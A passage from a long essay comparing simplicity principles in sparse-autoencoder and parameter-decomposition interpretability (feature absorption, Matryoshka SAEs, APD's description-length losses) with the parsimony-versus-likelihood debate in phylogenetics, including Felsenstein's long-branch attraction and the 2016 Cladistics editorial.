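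The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE's "starts with S" latent can stay off for the word "short". Let *p* be the network's direction for "starts with S" and *q* its direction for the word "short", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "short" is then *p* + *q*. A dictionary that contains *p* and *q* needs two latents of strength 1 to rebuild it, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has (*p* + *q*)/√2 in place of *q*, a single latent of strength √2 rebuilds the same vector at a penalty of about 1.41λ. This replacement doesn't raise the loss on other inputs, because *q* never occurs without *p*. The SAE's training loss is therefore lower when the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short".

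Chanin and colleagues checked that the exception came from the SAE and not from Gemma. Gemma could spell "short", and a simple classifier trained on its activations could detect that the word starts with S. Removing the "short" latent damaged Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took out that latent's component along the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

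They also built a toy case with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general one. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes the same pattern across toy-model studies, in which ordinary SAEs recover features in favourable conditions and fail in particular ways when features form a hierarchy. Absorption happens in these cases even though researchers built in the true features, so it is a poor argument against realism, but a strong one against assuming that the features an SAE finds are the network's own.

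Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They measured it only for first letters, but there is a general reason to expect it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that in an optimal dictionary for this kind of problem, no latent is active only while another is active. A latent for "comma" that fires only alongside one for "punctuation" breaks this rule. An optimal dictionary therefore has to split or absorb such a pair whether or not the network represents both, so feature splitting is not evidence that the network lacks the broader category.

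### Nested dictionaries

If flat dictionaries cannot hold a hierarchy, one remedy is to nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main SAE had 65,536 latents. It was trained on the sum of five reconstruction errors, one using only the first 2,048 latents, one using the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the smallest dictionary contains *p* but not *q*, the *p* latent has to fire on "short", or that dictionary's error goes up. A later latent then only needs to supply *q*.

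On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. One latent per letter was enough, where the standard SAE needed three. Its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to about 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved on almost all the benchmarks, while other designs often got worse.

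A larger dictionary therefore does less harm than it used to, but researchers still have to choose a series of sizes instead of a single one. Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten nested levels and chose five as a compromise, because three gave more absorption and ten gave latents that were harder to interpret. A meta-SAE still explained 42% of the variance in the nested dictionary's directions, down from 55%, so compounds remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

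The effect of sparsity can be calculated in a simple case. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family of concepts such as fruit, in which each member's direction is a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length α that is specific to the member. (They call it absorption when the parent direction replaces the members, which is not what Chanin and colleagues mean by the word.) Suppose *k* members are active at once and each active latent costs λ, however strong it is. Coding every member separately costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Coding only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²*k*. The parent alone is cheaper when

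λ > α²*k*/(*k* − 1)

The threshold is 2α² with two active members and 1.25α² with five, so the same activations can yield one "fruit" latent or separate "apple" and "pear" latents, depending on λ. Zhang and colleagues argue that nested training lowers the threshold to α² for any *k*, provided the smallest dictionary has learned the parent direction. In that case the parent always has a latent, but λ still determines whether its members are worth coding.

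### Different sizes as different resolutions

A realist can say that none of this variation matters, because dictionaries of different sizes describe the same structure at different resolutions and so don't contradict each other. Bricken and colleagues suggested something like this when they called small dictionaries summaries. On this view, choosing a dictionary size is like choosing where to cut a phenogram. A lower cut gives smaller groups but doesn't change the tree.

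The comparison can be tested, because every group at a lower cut of a phenogram falls inside exactly one group at a higher cut. SAE latents do not nest this way. Leask and colleagues found latents that matched several smaller ones, and Bricken and colleagues had already observed that latents both split and merge as dictionaries grow. When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents through SAEs of increasing size, many had more than one parent. They drew the result as a tree by assigning each latent to its most similar parent, which makes the nesting look much cleaner than it is. They acknowledge that this hides some of the structure.

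So the resolution reply fails if the single structure has to be a tree, though a weaker version that allows overlapping categories can survive. A latent for French texts about jazz could reasonably belong under both "French" and "jazz", and this overlap is compatible with a single underlying set of features. But the weaker version needs evidence that the same features appear in dictionaries of different sizes, because otherwise any two dictionaries could count as views of one structure.

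*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a long fixed list, and proves that larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity should recover more of the most common atoms. Latents found in a small dictionary should then persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Even a change of random seed alters some latents, so this is more stability than earlier work would suggest.

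A match here means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows the two directions to be up to 46 degrees apart. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close, but a direction that combines two features can still match one of them. One direction in a 2,048-latent dictionary was roughly 0.85 parts "starts with ab" and 0.36 parts "starts with a", and it would count as a match for a pure "ab" direction. Comparing when latents fire, instead of their directions, gave persistence of 60% and 66% in the two models. Those shares are still substantial, and they are the best evidence so far that some latents do not depend on dictionary size.

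Peng and colleagues also predicted that broad latents lost to splitting would return in larger dictionaries. For each of four two-letter beginnings, the table gives the share of inputs on which the best "starts with a" latent fired.

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

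The broad latent nearly disappears at the middle dictionary size and then returns at the largest, which we would not expect if larger dictionaries simply split latents more finely. However, the largest SAE could use 128 latents per input, while the two smaller ones could use only 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip vanished. They conclude that tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting. If so, the result depends less on dictionary size than it seemed to, and more on a sparsity setting whose correct value nobody knows in advance.

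This suggests an answer to Leask and colleagues. Peng and colleagues attribute compound latents to a dictionary with too few latents or too small a budget of active latents. For example, a 4,096-latent dictionary had one latent for the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the largest dictionary had separate latents for them. Leask and colleagues found compounds in large dictionaries, but the budget (L0) in their GPT-2 SAEs stayed near 40 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. On the atomic theory, that budget may have been too small. Training meta-SAEs on large dictionaries with bigger budgets would test this explanation. So would repeating the persistence experiment on the residual stream of a language model, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step.

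Dorrell's work gives reason to doubt that larger dictionaries always converge on atoms. He shows that with the penalty Bricken and colleagues used, an extremely wide dictionary keeps refining until it has a separate latent for every direction in which data points lie. In the "short" example, a dedicated latent for *p* + *q* incurs a penalty of 1.41λ, while separate latents incur 2λ, so with unlimited room adding the dedicated latent always lowers the penalty. Under a fixed budget of two or more latents this advantage disappears, because *p* and *q* already rebuild the vector exactly. Dorrell's limit requires far more latents than anyone would train, but so does the "unlimited dictionary" of the 2023 conjecture. Taken literally and with its original penalty, that conjecture leads to a catalogue of the data rather than a list of the network's features.

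## Parsimony in phylogenetics and when it misleads

The sparsity penalty used to train autoencoders is a simplicity rule. Systematists use another, *parsimony*, by which they prefer the evolutionary tree that requires the fewest character changes. Joseph Camin and Robert Sokal, a co-founder of phenetics, introduced it into the study of evolutionary trees in 1965. An evolutionary tree is a claim about the past, so biologists could ask whether the simplest tree is the true one, and they found conditions under which it is not.

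### Shared derived characters

Hennig distinguished ancestral from derived states of a character. Lizards and crocodiles both lack feathers, but so did the ancestor they share with birds, so this similarity is no evidence that crocodiles are closer to lizards than to birds. Feathers are a derived state, so their presence in both sparrows and ostriches is evidence that the two belong together. Systematists usually decide which state is derived by looking at an *outgroup*, a species that other evidence places outside the group they are studying.

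A trait that evolved once and never disappeared marks exactly the descendants of the lineage in which it arose. If all derived traits were like this, the groups they marked would fit together on a single tree. In practice traits conflict, as when wings would group bats with birds but hair groups them with mice. Hennig's *auxiliary principle* was to presume that a shared derived trait is homologous unless there is evidence otherwise. But when two traits conflict, at least one of these presumptions must be given up.

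Farris (1983), in *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*, argued that the auxiliary principle amounts to parsimony, because it tells systematists not to suppose more homoplasy than necessary. A rival approach, the compatibility or "clique" method, keeps the largest set of characters that fit one tree without any homoplasy and discards the rest. Thomas Duncan claimed in 1984 that this was Hennig's real method. Farris and Kluge (1986), in *Synapomorphy, Parsimony, and Evidence*, disagreed because Hennig had used traits that arose more than once as evidence for groups. Farris also thought that discarding characters achieved little. Systematists who use cliques still interpret the remaining characters by avoiding homoplasy, and discarding the conflicting ones wouldn't justify that practice if it were unsound.

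### Counting the steps

In a simple example, four species, A, B, C and D, are compared on three characters, each with state 0 or 1. The species' states, in the order ABCD, are 1100 for the first character, 1100 for the second and 1010 for the third. There are three ways to join four species in an unrooted tree, which doesn't specify where the oldest ancestor was. In the tree AB|CD, a middle branch separates A and B from C and D.

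| Character | AB\|CD | AC\|BD | AD\|BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1010 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total steps | 4 | 5 | 6 |

On AB|CD, one change on the middle branch accounts for 1100, but 1010 needs two, such as one on the branch to A and another on the branch to C. AB|CD needs the fewest changes in total, so it is the most parsimonious tree. The search becomes difficult with more species, because ten species allow more than two million unrooted trees. Several trees may also tie for the fewest changes.

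The *consistency index* measures how well the characters fit a tree. To calculate it, we find the fewest changes each character could need on any tree, add these up, and divide by the number of changes the characters need on this tree. Each of the three characters here needs at least one change, so the index is 3/4 for AB|CD, 3/5 for AC|BD and 3/6 for AD|BC. An index of 1 would mean no homoplasy. Characters that favour no tree can inflate the index. For example, a character such as 1000, in which only A differs, needs one change on every tree. Adding ten such characters would raise the index of AB|CD from 3/4 to 13/14 without adding any evidence for that tree.

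The species and their traits are the same whichever tree we choose, but 1010 is homoplastic on AB|CD, while both copies of 1100 are homoplastic on AC|BD instead. Whether a trait really evolved twice is a historical fact, but a systematist who has only these data has to rely on the chosen tree to decide which traits to call homoplastic.

Suppose the systematist now finds two more characters with the pattern 1010. AB|CD then needs eight steps and AC|BD only seven, so the original 1010 character stops being homoplastic and becomes evidence for a clade. Giving that character a weight of three would have had the same effect. As Farris points out, such a weight treats one character as three independent ones. The number of steps also doesn't determine which changes occurred. On AB|CD, 1010 takes two steps whether the trait was gained in A and C or lost in B and D.

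### Farris's defence

Farris rejected the frequent criticism that a method that minimises homoplasy must assume homoplasy is rare. He compared it to fitting a straight line to scattered points, which minimises the leftover variation without assuming that this variation is small. If the points are widely scattered, the line is less certain, but it is still the best estimate.

Farris's positive argument was about *ad hoc* hypotheses, whose only support is that they save a theory from a conflicting observation. If a systematist prefers a tree that conflicts with a character, and close study gives no reason to doubt the character, then saying that it evolved twice is *ad hoc*. If systematists could use such hypotheses freely, no observation could count against any tree. Farris also held that a tree explains a similarity between species only if, on that tree, they could have inherited it from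 a common ancestor, so the tree with the least homoplasy explains the most.

Farris noticed an asymmetry between the characters that conflict with a tree and those that agree with it. Suppose ten independent characters group A with B, and one groups B with C. If A and B are closest relatives, the one conflicting character must be homoplastic, but some or all of the other ten could have evolved separately too. Now suppose homoplasy is so common that only one of the eleven characters reflects ancestry, and it is equally likely to be any of them. The odds are still ten to one that it groups A with B. If all eleven are homoplastic, they are no evidence for any tree. Farris concluded that abundant homoplasy can weaken the case for the most parsimonious tree but can never, by itself, favour another.

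I think this answers the simple objection, but "equally well" assumes that homoplasy doesn't tend to produce one particular wrong grouping. The analogy with line-fitting has the same limit. Least squares can tolerate large errors, but not errors that push the line systematically one way. If an instrument reads too high at one end of its scale, the best-fitting line will have the wrong slope no matter how many readings one takes.

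### When more data makes the error surer

*Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* (Felsenstein, 1978) had already shown how homoplasy could be lopsided in this way. In its four-species case, the true tree is AB|CD. A character changes state with probability *p* on the branches to A and C, and with probability *q* on the branches to B and D and on the middle branch. Changes in either direction are equally likely, and all characters evolve independently with the same probabilities. If *p* is much larger than *q*, A and C are on "long" branches, either because those lineages evolved faster or because they had more time.

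With four species, only characters that divide them two against two can favour one tree over another. If all four species agree, no tree needs any steps, and if one differs from the other three, every tree needs one step. With enough characters, parsimony therefore selects the tree whose two-against-two pattern is most probable.

The pattern that supports the true tree arises most simply from a single change on the middle branch, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*)²(1 − *q*)². The pattern that wrongly joins A and C arises most simply from separate changes on their two branches, which has probability *p*²(1 − *q*)³. For *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, these probabilities are about 0.029 and 0.117, so the two changes on long branches are four times as likely as the single change on the short middle branch.

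Other combinations of changes produce the same patterns, so the full calculation has to add them up.

| Pattern (the two pairs differ) | Supports | Middle branch unchanged | Middle branch changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = B, C = D | AB\|CD, the true tree | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.068 |
| A = C, B = D | AC\|BD | 0.120 | 0.004 | 0.124 |
| A = D, B = C | AD\|BC | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.052 |

To find when this happens in general, write

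*S* = 2*pq*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

*U* = *p*²(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)²*q*²

*V* = (1 − *p*)²(1 − *q*)² + *p*²*q*²

If the middle branch does not change, the true pattern appears when only A and B change or only C and D do, which has probability *S*. If the middle branch does change, the true pattern appears when none or all of the four outer branches change, which has probability *V*. The total probability of the true pattern is (1 − *q*)*S* + *qV*. The same reasoning gives (1 − *q*)*U* + *qS* for the misleading pattern, where *U* is the probability that only A and C change or only B and D do.

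The misleading total minus the true one is (1 − *q*)(*U* − *S*) − *q*(*V* − *S*). Both brackets are perfect squares: *U* − *S* = (*p* − *q*)² and *V* − *S* = (1 − *p* − *q*)². Substituting these and simplifying gives

(1 − 2*q*)(*p*² − *q*(1 − *q*))

When *q* is below 1/2, the left-hand factor is positive, so the misleading pattern is more common exactly when

*p*² > *q*(1 − *q*)

The pattern for AD|BC never beats the misleading one, which exceeds it by (1 − 2*q*)(*p* − *q*)².

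With *q* = 0.1, parsimony fails once *p* passes 0.3. With *q* = 0.01, it fails once *p* passes about 0.1, so parsimony can mislead even when change is fairly improbable on every branch, if the branches are unequal enough. Slowing all change down helps if the ratio of *p* to *q* stays fixed. When *p* is four times *q*, parsimony fails if *q* > 1/17, so it fails at *q* = 0.1 but succeeds at *q* = 0.05.

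In a sample of 100 characters with *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, we would expect about 12 with the misleading pattern and 7 with the true one. The true pattern would still come out ahead a little under one time in ten. With 1,000 characters, we would expect 124 and 68, and the chance of the true pattern coming out ahead is far below one in a thousand. Statisticians call an estimator *consistent* if it converges on the truth as data accumulate. (This is unrelated to the consistency index.) Parsimony is inconsistent here, so collecting more data makes a systematist more confident in the wrong tree.

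This error, which biologists now call *long-branch attraction*, comes partly from the characters that parsimony ignores. In the example, A alone differs from the other three species in about 18% of characters, and B alone in about 6%. That is strong evidence that A's branch is longer than B's, but these characters need one step on every tree, so they don't affect which tree parsimony picks. *Maximum likelihood*, the main alternative, uses them. For each tree, it finds the branch probabilities that make all the data most probable, then picks the tree that gives the data the highest probability. Under Felsenstein's model, it converges on AB|CD.

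Felsenstein wrote that readers could take his result as a warning about parsimony or, if they thought the conditions extreme enough, as a validation of it. He admitted that real characters hardly ever follow one probability model or evolve independently. But he thought pointing this out was no defence of parsimony, because it left open how the method would behave under more realistic conditions.

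### Does the model have to be realistic?

Farris objected that organisms have a limited number of characters and that systematists do not sample them at random. A morphologist who looks closely at two similar structures will often discover that they evolved separately and score them as different, whereas in Felsenstein's model nobody can tell them apart. New evidence may also consist of fossils instead of more characters, and fossils can break a long branch into short ones. His main objection was that a method is consistent only relative to a model. If the model is false, likelihood's success under it does not guarantee success on real organisms. Farris compared worrying about Felsenstein's cases to worrying about Descartes' deceiving demon.

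Much of this is right, but the demon is a poor comparison because biologists can look for unequal rates of evolution, while nobody can check for a demon. Farris himself thought rates were unequal. He objected to an earlier model in which all lineages evolve at the same rate, remarking that horseshoe crabs have probably evolved more slowly than insects. Such differences can make parsimony misleading. He also conceded that parsimony does assume something about evolution, namely that Felsenstein's models are unrealistic.

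In *Reconstructing the Past*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1988) argued that no general principle makes simpler hypotheses more likely to be true. Whether simplicity is evidence depends on assumptions about the process that produced the data, and those assumptions may not hold in every case. Under Felsenstein's model, for example, counting steps is a good guide when *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, but a bad one when *p* is 0.4.

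It is harder to say exactly what parsimony assumes. Sober (2004), in *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood*, points out that people often confuse conditions sufficient to justify the method with conditions it requires. Felsenstein showed in 1973 that parsimony and likelihood choose the same tree when change is rare enough, but other conditions might also make them agree. Sober counts something as an assumption of parsimony only if it must be true whenever the method is legitimate, and he proposed counting the method as legitimate when it ranks trees in the same order as likelihood.

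### One model on which parsimony and likelihood agree

Christopher Tuffley and Mike Steel proved in 1997 that maximum parsimony and maximum likelihood select the same tree under a model with "no common mechanism". In this model, each character has its own probability of change on each branch, so one character may be likely to change on a branch where another is not. For a given character and branch, changes to each of the other states are equally probable.

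The three characters from the earlier example show how this agreement arises. Each character can now have its own probabilities of change, chosen to maximize its likelihood. For 1100 on AB|CD, the best probability is 1/2 on the middle branch, the highest value the model allows, and zero elsewhere. The starting state also has probability 1/2, so the character's likelihood is 1/4. For 1010, which needs two changes, the maximum likelihood is 1/8. Multiplying the likelihoods of the three characters gives 1/128 for AB|CD. Each additional step halves the likelihood, which gives 1/256 for AC|BD and 1/512 for AD|BC. Ranking the trees by likelihood therefore gives the same order as ranking them by number of steps.

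This model doesn't imply that homoplasy is rare, so Sober reasons that parsimony doesn't assume it is, and that Farris was right on this point. But the same approach also shows that parsimony has assumptions. If parsimony and likelihood rank trees differently under some model, as they do under Felsenstein's four-species model, then parsimony, judged by likelihood, assumes that the model is false. Anyone who rejects likelihood as the standard can also reject this argument, but they then need another account of when fewer steps are a sign of truth.

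The equivalence doesn't vindicate parsimony, though systematists sometimes cite it as if it did. One reason is that the model has an enormous number of parameters. Huelsenbeck (2008) notes that each new character adds 2*n* − 3 parameters for *n* species, so 1,000 characters in four species would require 5,000. Sober compares this to tossing 50 pennies once each and estimating a separate probability for every coin. The best-fitting estimate is that each coin that landed heads was certain to do so, which is useless for predicting the next toss.

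The equivalence also does not protect against long-branch attraction. The no-common-mechanism model allows Felsenstein's case, in which all characters happen to have the same probabilities. Likelihood under this model gives the same tree as parsimony, so in that case it converges on the same wrong tree. *Revisiting an equivalence between maximum parsimony and maximum likelihood methods in phylogenetics* (2010) shows that the two methods may no longer agree if one puts a lower ceiling on the probability of change or requires a steady evolutionary clock.

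Likelihood has a problem of its own, since a tree by itself does not make any observation probable or improbable. The hypothesis that humans and chimpanzees are closest relatives implies nothing about how often their DNA should match without a model of how DNA changes. All such models are idealised, so Sober advises comparing the trees under several of them, with a penalty for extra parameters, and trusting a tree more if it does well across the range. A pheneticist could make the same kind of check by changing the similarity coefficient.

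### Traits that evolved once and still mislead

Rickert, Fan and Hahn (2024), in *Inconsistency of parsimony under the multispecies coalescent*, show that parsimony isn't safe even when there is no homoplasy. Farris had defended the method as a way to avoid unnecessary homoplasy, which suggests that it should be safe in that case.

Populations usually carry several versions of a gene. Suppose a mutation arises once in an ancestral population, which then splits into C and the ancestor of A and B. That ancestor soon splits too, and both the old and new versions of the gene persist through the two splits. By chance, A and C may end up with the new version while B keeps only the old one. A and B are still each other's closest relatives, but the gene's family tree differs from that of the species. Biologists call this *incomplete lineage sorting*, and it is most common when splits follow each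 other quickly.

Even a systematist who knew the true species tree would count two changes for this trait and wrongly label it homoplastic, though it arose only once.

Rickert and colleagues studied what happens when biologists join sequences from many genes end to end and look for the most parsimonious tree. In their model, every mutation occurs at a new position in the DNA, so there is no homoplasy, meaning that no trait evolves twice. For unrooted trees of five species, parsimony always converges on the true tree. For unrooted trees of six or more species, and rooted trees of five or more, it converges on a wrong tree for some sets of branch lengths, including many biologically realistic ones. Checking for homoplasy would not reveal these errors, because they occur without it.

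### The *Cladistics* editorial

In January 2016, an editorial in *Cladistics*, the Willi Hennig Society's journal, stated that the journal's "epistemological paradigm" was parsimony. The editors asked authors to analyse their data with parsimony and, if other methods gave the same result, to present the parsimony tree. Authors who preferred a less parsimonious tree could publish it but should be ready to defend it "on philosophical grounds". The editors did not accept statistical inconsistency as a philosophical reason to reject parsimony, arguing that any method can give wrong results.

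Many biologists objected, including Eisen (2016) in *cladistics journal drops science for dogma*, and the argument spread on Twitter under the tag #parsimonygate. In *#ParsimonyGate* (2016), a self-described reformed "hardcore" cladist thinks most systematists are cladists, but calls hardcore only those who think parsimony is the most reasonable tool for inferring trees, if not the only one. One can accept Hennig's view that groups should be clades without accepting that looking for the tree with the fewest steps is the best way to find them.

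Brower, one of the journal's editors, later defended the policy in a lecture, *Systematics and Parsimony*. He explains that the editors wanted fewer submissions that had little to do with the journal's approach. He thinks the advice to interpret nature parsimoniously doesn't require anyone to claim that nature is parsimonious. He says cladists prefer the shortest tree because it needs the fewest ad hoc hypotheses, not because they believe it is more likely to be true. He adds that we never know the right answer for real organisms, so we can't tell whether a method is converging on it.

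Brower and Rindal also looked at published studies that had used both parsimony and a model-based method. In more than 99% of cases, the results did not differ enough for the authors to think it worth mentioning. This is evidence that the choice of method often matters little, but the measure is lenient, because authors may not mention a small rearrangement or one outside the group they care about. Sober (2012), in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, writes that biologists often have data sets on which the two methods disagree about the best tree. Both statements can be true if most of the disagreements are minor. Agreement between methods does not prove that they are accurate, as Brower recognises when he says that if parsimony regularly goes wrong, the models do too.

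If, as his defence allows, the shortest tree is no more likely to be true than its rivals, Felsenstein's result doesn't count against it, but then it is unclear why anyone who wants to know about ancestry should prefer it. Brady, in *Parsimony, Hierarchy, and Biological Implications*, accepts something close to this and treats parsimony as a requirement of drawing the diagram, with no biological implications. That is a coherent account of how to summarise a table of characters, but most people who draw evolutionary trees want more than a summary.

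### Testing the rule against the tree

Brower is too pessimistic about testing. Biologists can simulate evolution along a tree they have chosen, give the sequences to each method and see which tree it infers. They have also bred lineages in the laboratory and recorded their ancestry. Such tests depend on how closely the simulation resembles real evolution, but they can show where a method fails and how badly.

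Howard-Snyder, Dumm and colleagues (2025), in *The structure of deviations from maximum parsimony for densely-sampled data*, did this for SARS-CoV-2, which has been sequenced so often that one sample often differs from another by a single mutation or none. They simulated 200 trees under realistic conditions and found that the true tree was rarely among the most parsimonious ones, but usually close to them. In at least 53.5% of the simulations, the whole difference between the true tree and the nearest most parsimonious one came from cases where the same mutation had occurred independently on sister branches. Knowing this, they could alter the most parsimonious trees in the same way and get better estimates of how much to trust each clade.

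As we would expect from Felsenstein's condition, parsimony does well here because the branches are so short that the same position almost never mutates twice on one of them. *Online Phylogenetics with matOptimize Produces Equivalent Trees and is Dramatically More Efficient* reports that in most experiments on this virus, parsimony programs found better trees than the likelihood programs that were fast enough to use, even when the trees were judged by likelihood.

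The evidence for anatomical characters is more mixed. According to *Performance of tree-building methods using a morphological dataset*, many recent simulations have favoured Bayesian methods, which also rely on a model of evolution, but another found that Bayesian inference and a weighted form of parsimony converge as the number of characters grows. Biologists can also check trees based on anatomy against trees based on DNA. *Phylogenetic congruence, conflict and consilience between molecular and morphological data* finds that Bayesian consensus trees from anatomy match the DNA trees better than parsimony ones do. Much of this advantage comes from differences in how many uncertain branchings the two kinds of consensus tree leave unresolved, and it disappears in comparisons of fully resolved trees.

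These tests are possible because the lineages split in some order whether or not that order gives the tree with the fewest steps. Biologists can therefore ask how often the shortest tree is the true one, and under what conditions. Chanin and colleagues could ask the same question about sparse autoencoders in their toy case because they had put the features there themselves. More data of the same kind would not have corrected the absorption they found. In a language model, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with. A researcher can still claim that the network probably uses the simplest decomposition, and evidence could count against that claim. But if "the network's mechanisms" just means the parts in its simplest description, the simplicity rule is right about them by definition, and we learn nothing from its success.

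## Shortest description as a test of network mechanisms

Some interpretability researchers define a network's mechanisms by their simplicity. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) consider it reasonable to define the mechanisms as the components that minimise the total description length of the network's behaviour, per input, over the training data. VPD descends from their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Such a definition requires a measure of description length, and different measures can pick out different mechanisms.

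### Minimum description length

Under the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, we choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest total encoding of the hypothesis and the data. Naming one of *n* equally likely options takes log₂(*n*) bits, so naming one of eight takes three bits. An event of probability *p* takes −log₂(*p*) bits, so more likely events take fewer bits.

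Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. If we treat it as fair, recording the tosses takes 1,000 bits. If we first state the number of heads, which takes about 10 bits, we can use a code suited to a 90% coin and record the tosses in about 469 more. The biased-coin hypothesis therefore gives a much shorter description. But if a coin lands heads six times in 10 tosses, stating the bias takes 3.5 bits and shortens the record of the tosses by only 0.3, so the fair-coin hypothesis gives the shorter description. Under MDL, we accept a more complicated hypothesis only when it saves more bits in recording the data than it takes to state.

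Choosing the shortest description looks less arbitrary than counting changes on a tree or penalising active latents with a hand-picked λ, because everything is measured in the same unit, but someone still has to choose the code used to write the descriptions.

### How APD turns bits into losses

APD requires its parameter components to be faithful (they add up to the network's weights), minimal (few are needed on any one input) and simple. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network with only the *k* largest contributors and trains them to reproduce the original output. A second loss penalises any difference between the components' sum and the real weights. A third penalises the *rank* of the active components, which is the number of independent directions their matrices respond to.

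Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity by counting the bits needed to report which of *C* components were active on an input, and how strongly. Each active component costs log₂(*C*) bits for its index. Each rank-one piece inside it costs α bits for its strength. The total for one input is

log₂(*C*) × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components)

The first term becomes the minimality loss and the second becomes the simplicity loss. Faithfulness is an extra requirement that ties the description to this network rather than another with the same behaviour.

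The weight α decides when two pieces count as one component. If two rank-one pieces are always active together, merging them saves an index. If they are only sometimes active together, a merged component forces us to describe both when only one is needed. Suppose each is active equally often, and one is active on a share *q* of the occasions when the other is. Merging them then shortens the description when

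α < (*q*/(1 − *q*)) × log₂(*C*)/2

With 1,024 components, log₂(*C*) is 10. Pieces then merge if they coincide more than a sixth of the time at α = 1, more than half the time at α = 5, and more than 80% of the time at α = 20. At α = 0, rank adds nothing to the description length, so all the components merge into one, the whole network, whose index takes log₂(1) = 0 bits. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

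Braun and colleagues accept that α effectively sets the resolution of the decomposition. In the derivation, α is the number of bits of precision for a strength. The right precision depends on what the reader wants to do with the description, so it can't be determined from the network alone.

### Coloured shapes

Leask and colleagues give an example in which the simplest description is one most people would not expect. A network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one for the same square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents because fewer are active at once.

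Counting bits seems to give the same result, at least if we describe an input by listing the active latents. If all nine combinations are equally common, two indices from a list of six take 2 log₂(6) = 5.17 bits, and one index from a list of nine takes log₂(9) = 3.17. But the six-latent code wastes bits on messages that never occur, such as "red, green", and better codes for the same six latents remove this waste.

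| Latents | Code | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate | Two indices, in order | 5.17 |
| Six separate | One of the 15 unordered pairs | 3.91 |
| Six separate | One colour and one shape | 3.17 |
| Nine compound | One index | 3.17 |

The description must also include the dictionary. If each latent's direction consists of 768 numbers at eight bits each, it takes 6,144 bits, so a dictionary of nine latents is 18,432 bits longer than a dictionary of six. Under the most wasteful code, the nine latents save two bits per input, which offsets the longer dictionary after 9,216 inputs. Under the code that uses the fact that each input has one colour and one shape, they never save enough to offset it. So whether six or nine latents give the shorter description of the same activations depends on the code and sometimes on how much data there is.

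A realist can reply that the wasteful code is simply a bad one. In a sufficiently general language, we could state the rule "one colour, one shape" once, using a few bits, and save two bits on every input after that. This explains why the six latents seem more natural. However, there is no general procedure for finding the shortest description in such a language, so practical methods use much narrower codes. An SAE's sparsity penalty, for example, cannot express the rule about colours and shapes.

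The answer also depends on which inputs occur. If all the circles are red, all the squares green and all the triangles blue, three compound latents describe each input in 1.58 bits. A description of the activations then doesn't show whether the network's later layers still handle colour and shape separately. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find this out from the weights.

### The lookup table

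APD was hard to use on anything but very small networks because each component was as large as the whole network, the method worked only for a narrow range of settings, and gradient estimates of a component's importance can be inaccurate. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the large components with rank-one *subcomponents* and the gradient estimates with random removals. They also note that faithfulness, minimality and simplicity can conflict, and say they weight each by how much they care about it. VPD keeps the subcomponents and adds removals chosen to do as much damage as possible.

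The tests are this harsh because a short description can have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition with one made-up component for every training input. Each component, used alone, gives the network's output on its own input and is labelled unimportant on all others. One last component, labelled unimportant on every input, makes the components sum to the network's real weights. This decomposition matches the weights exactly and needs only one component per input, but it is just a lookup table of the training data, which one could build without looking inside the network.

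The lookup table also has a very short description by APD's measure. For a million inputs, naming the active component takes about 20 bits, compared with about 2,700 for naming 205 of VPD's 9,972 live subcomponents. The lookup table would fail a full MDL calculation because its dictionary grows with the data. APD's formula leaves out the length of the dictionary. VPD's later grouping step does too, on the grounds that the dictionary is described only once and its length becomes negligible for large datasets, but that is true only if the dictionary stays the same size.

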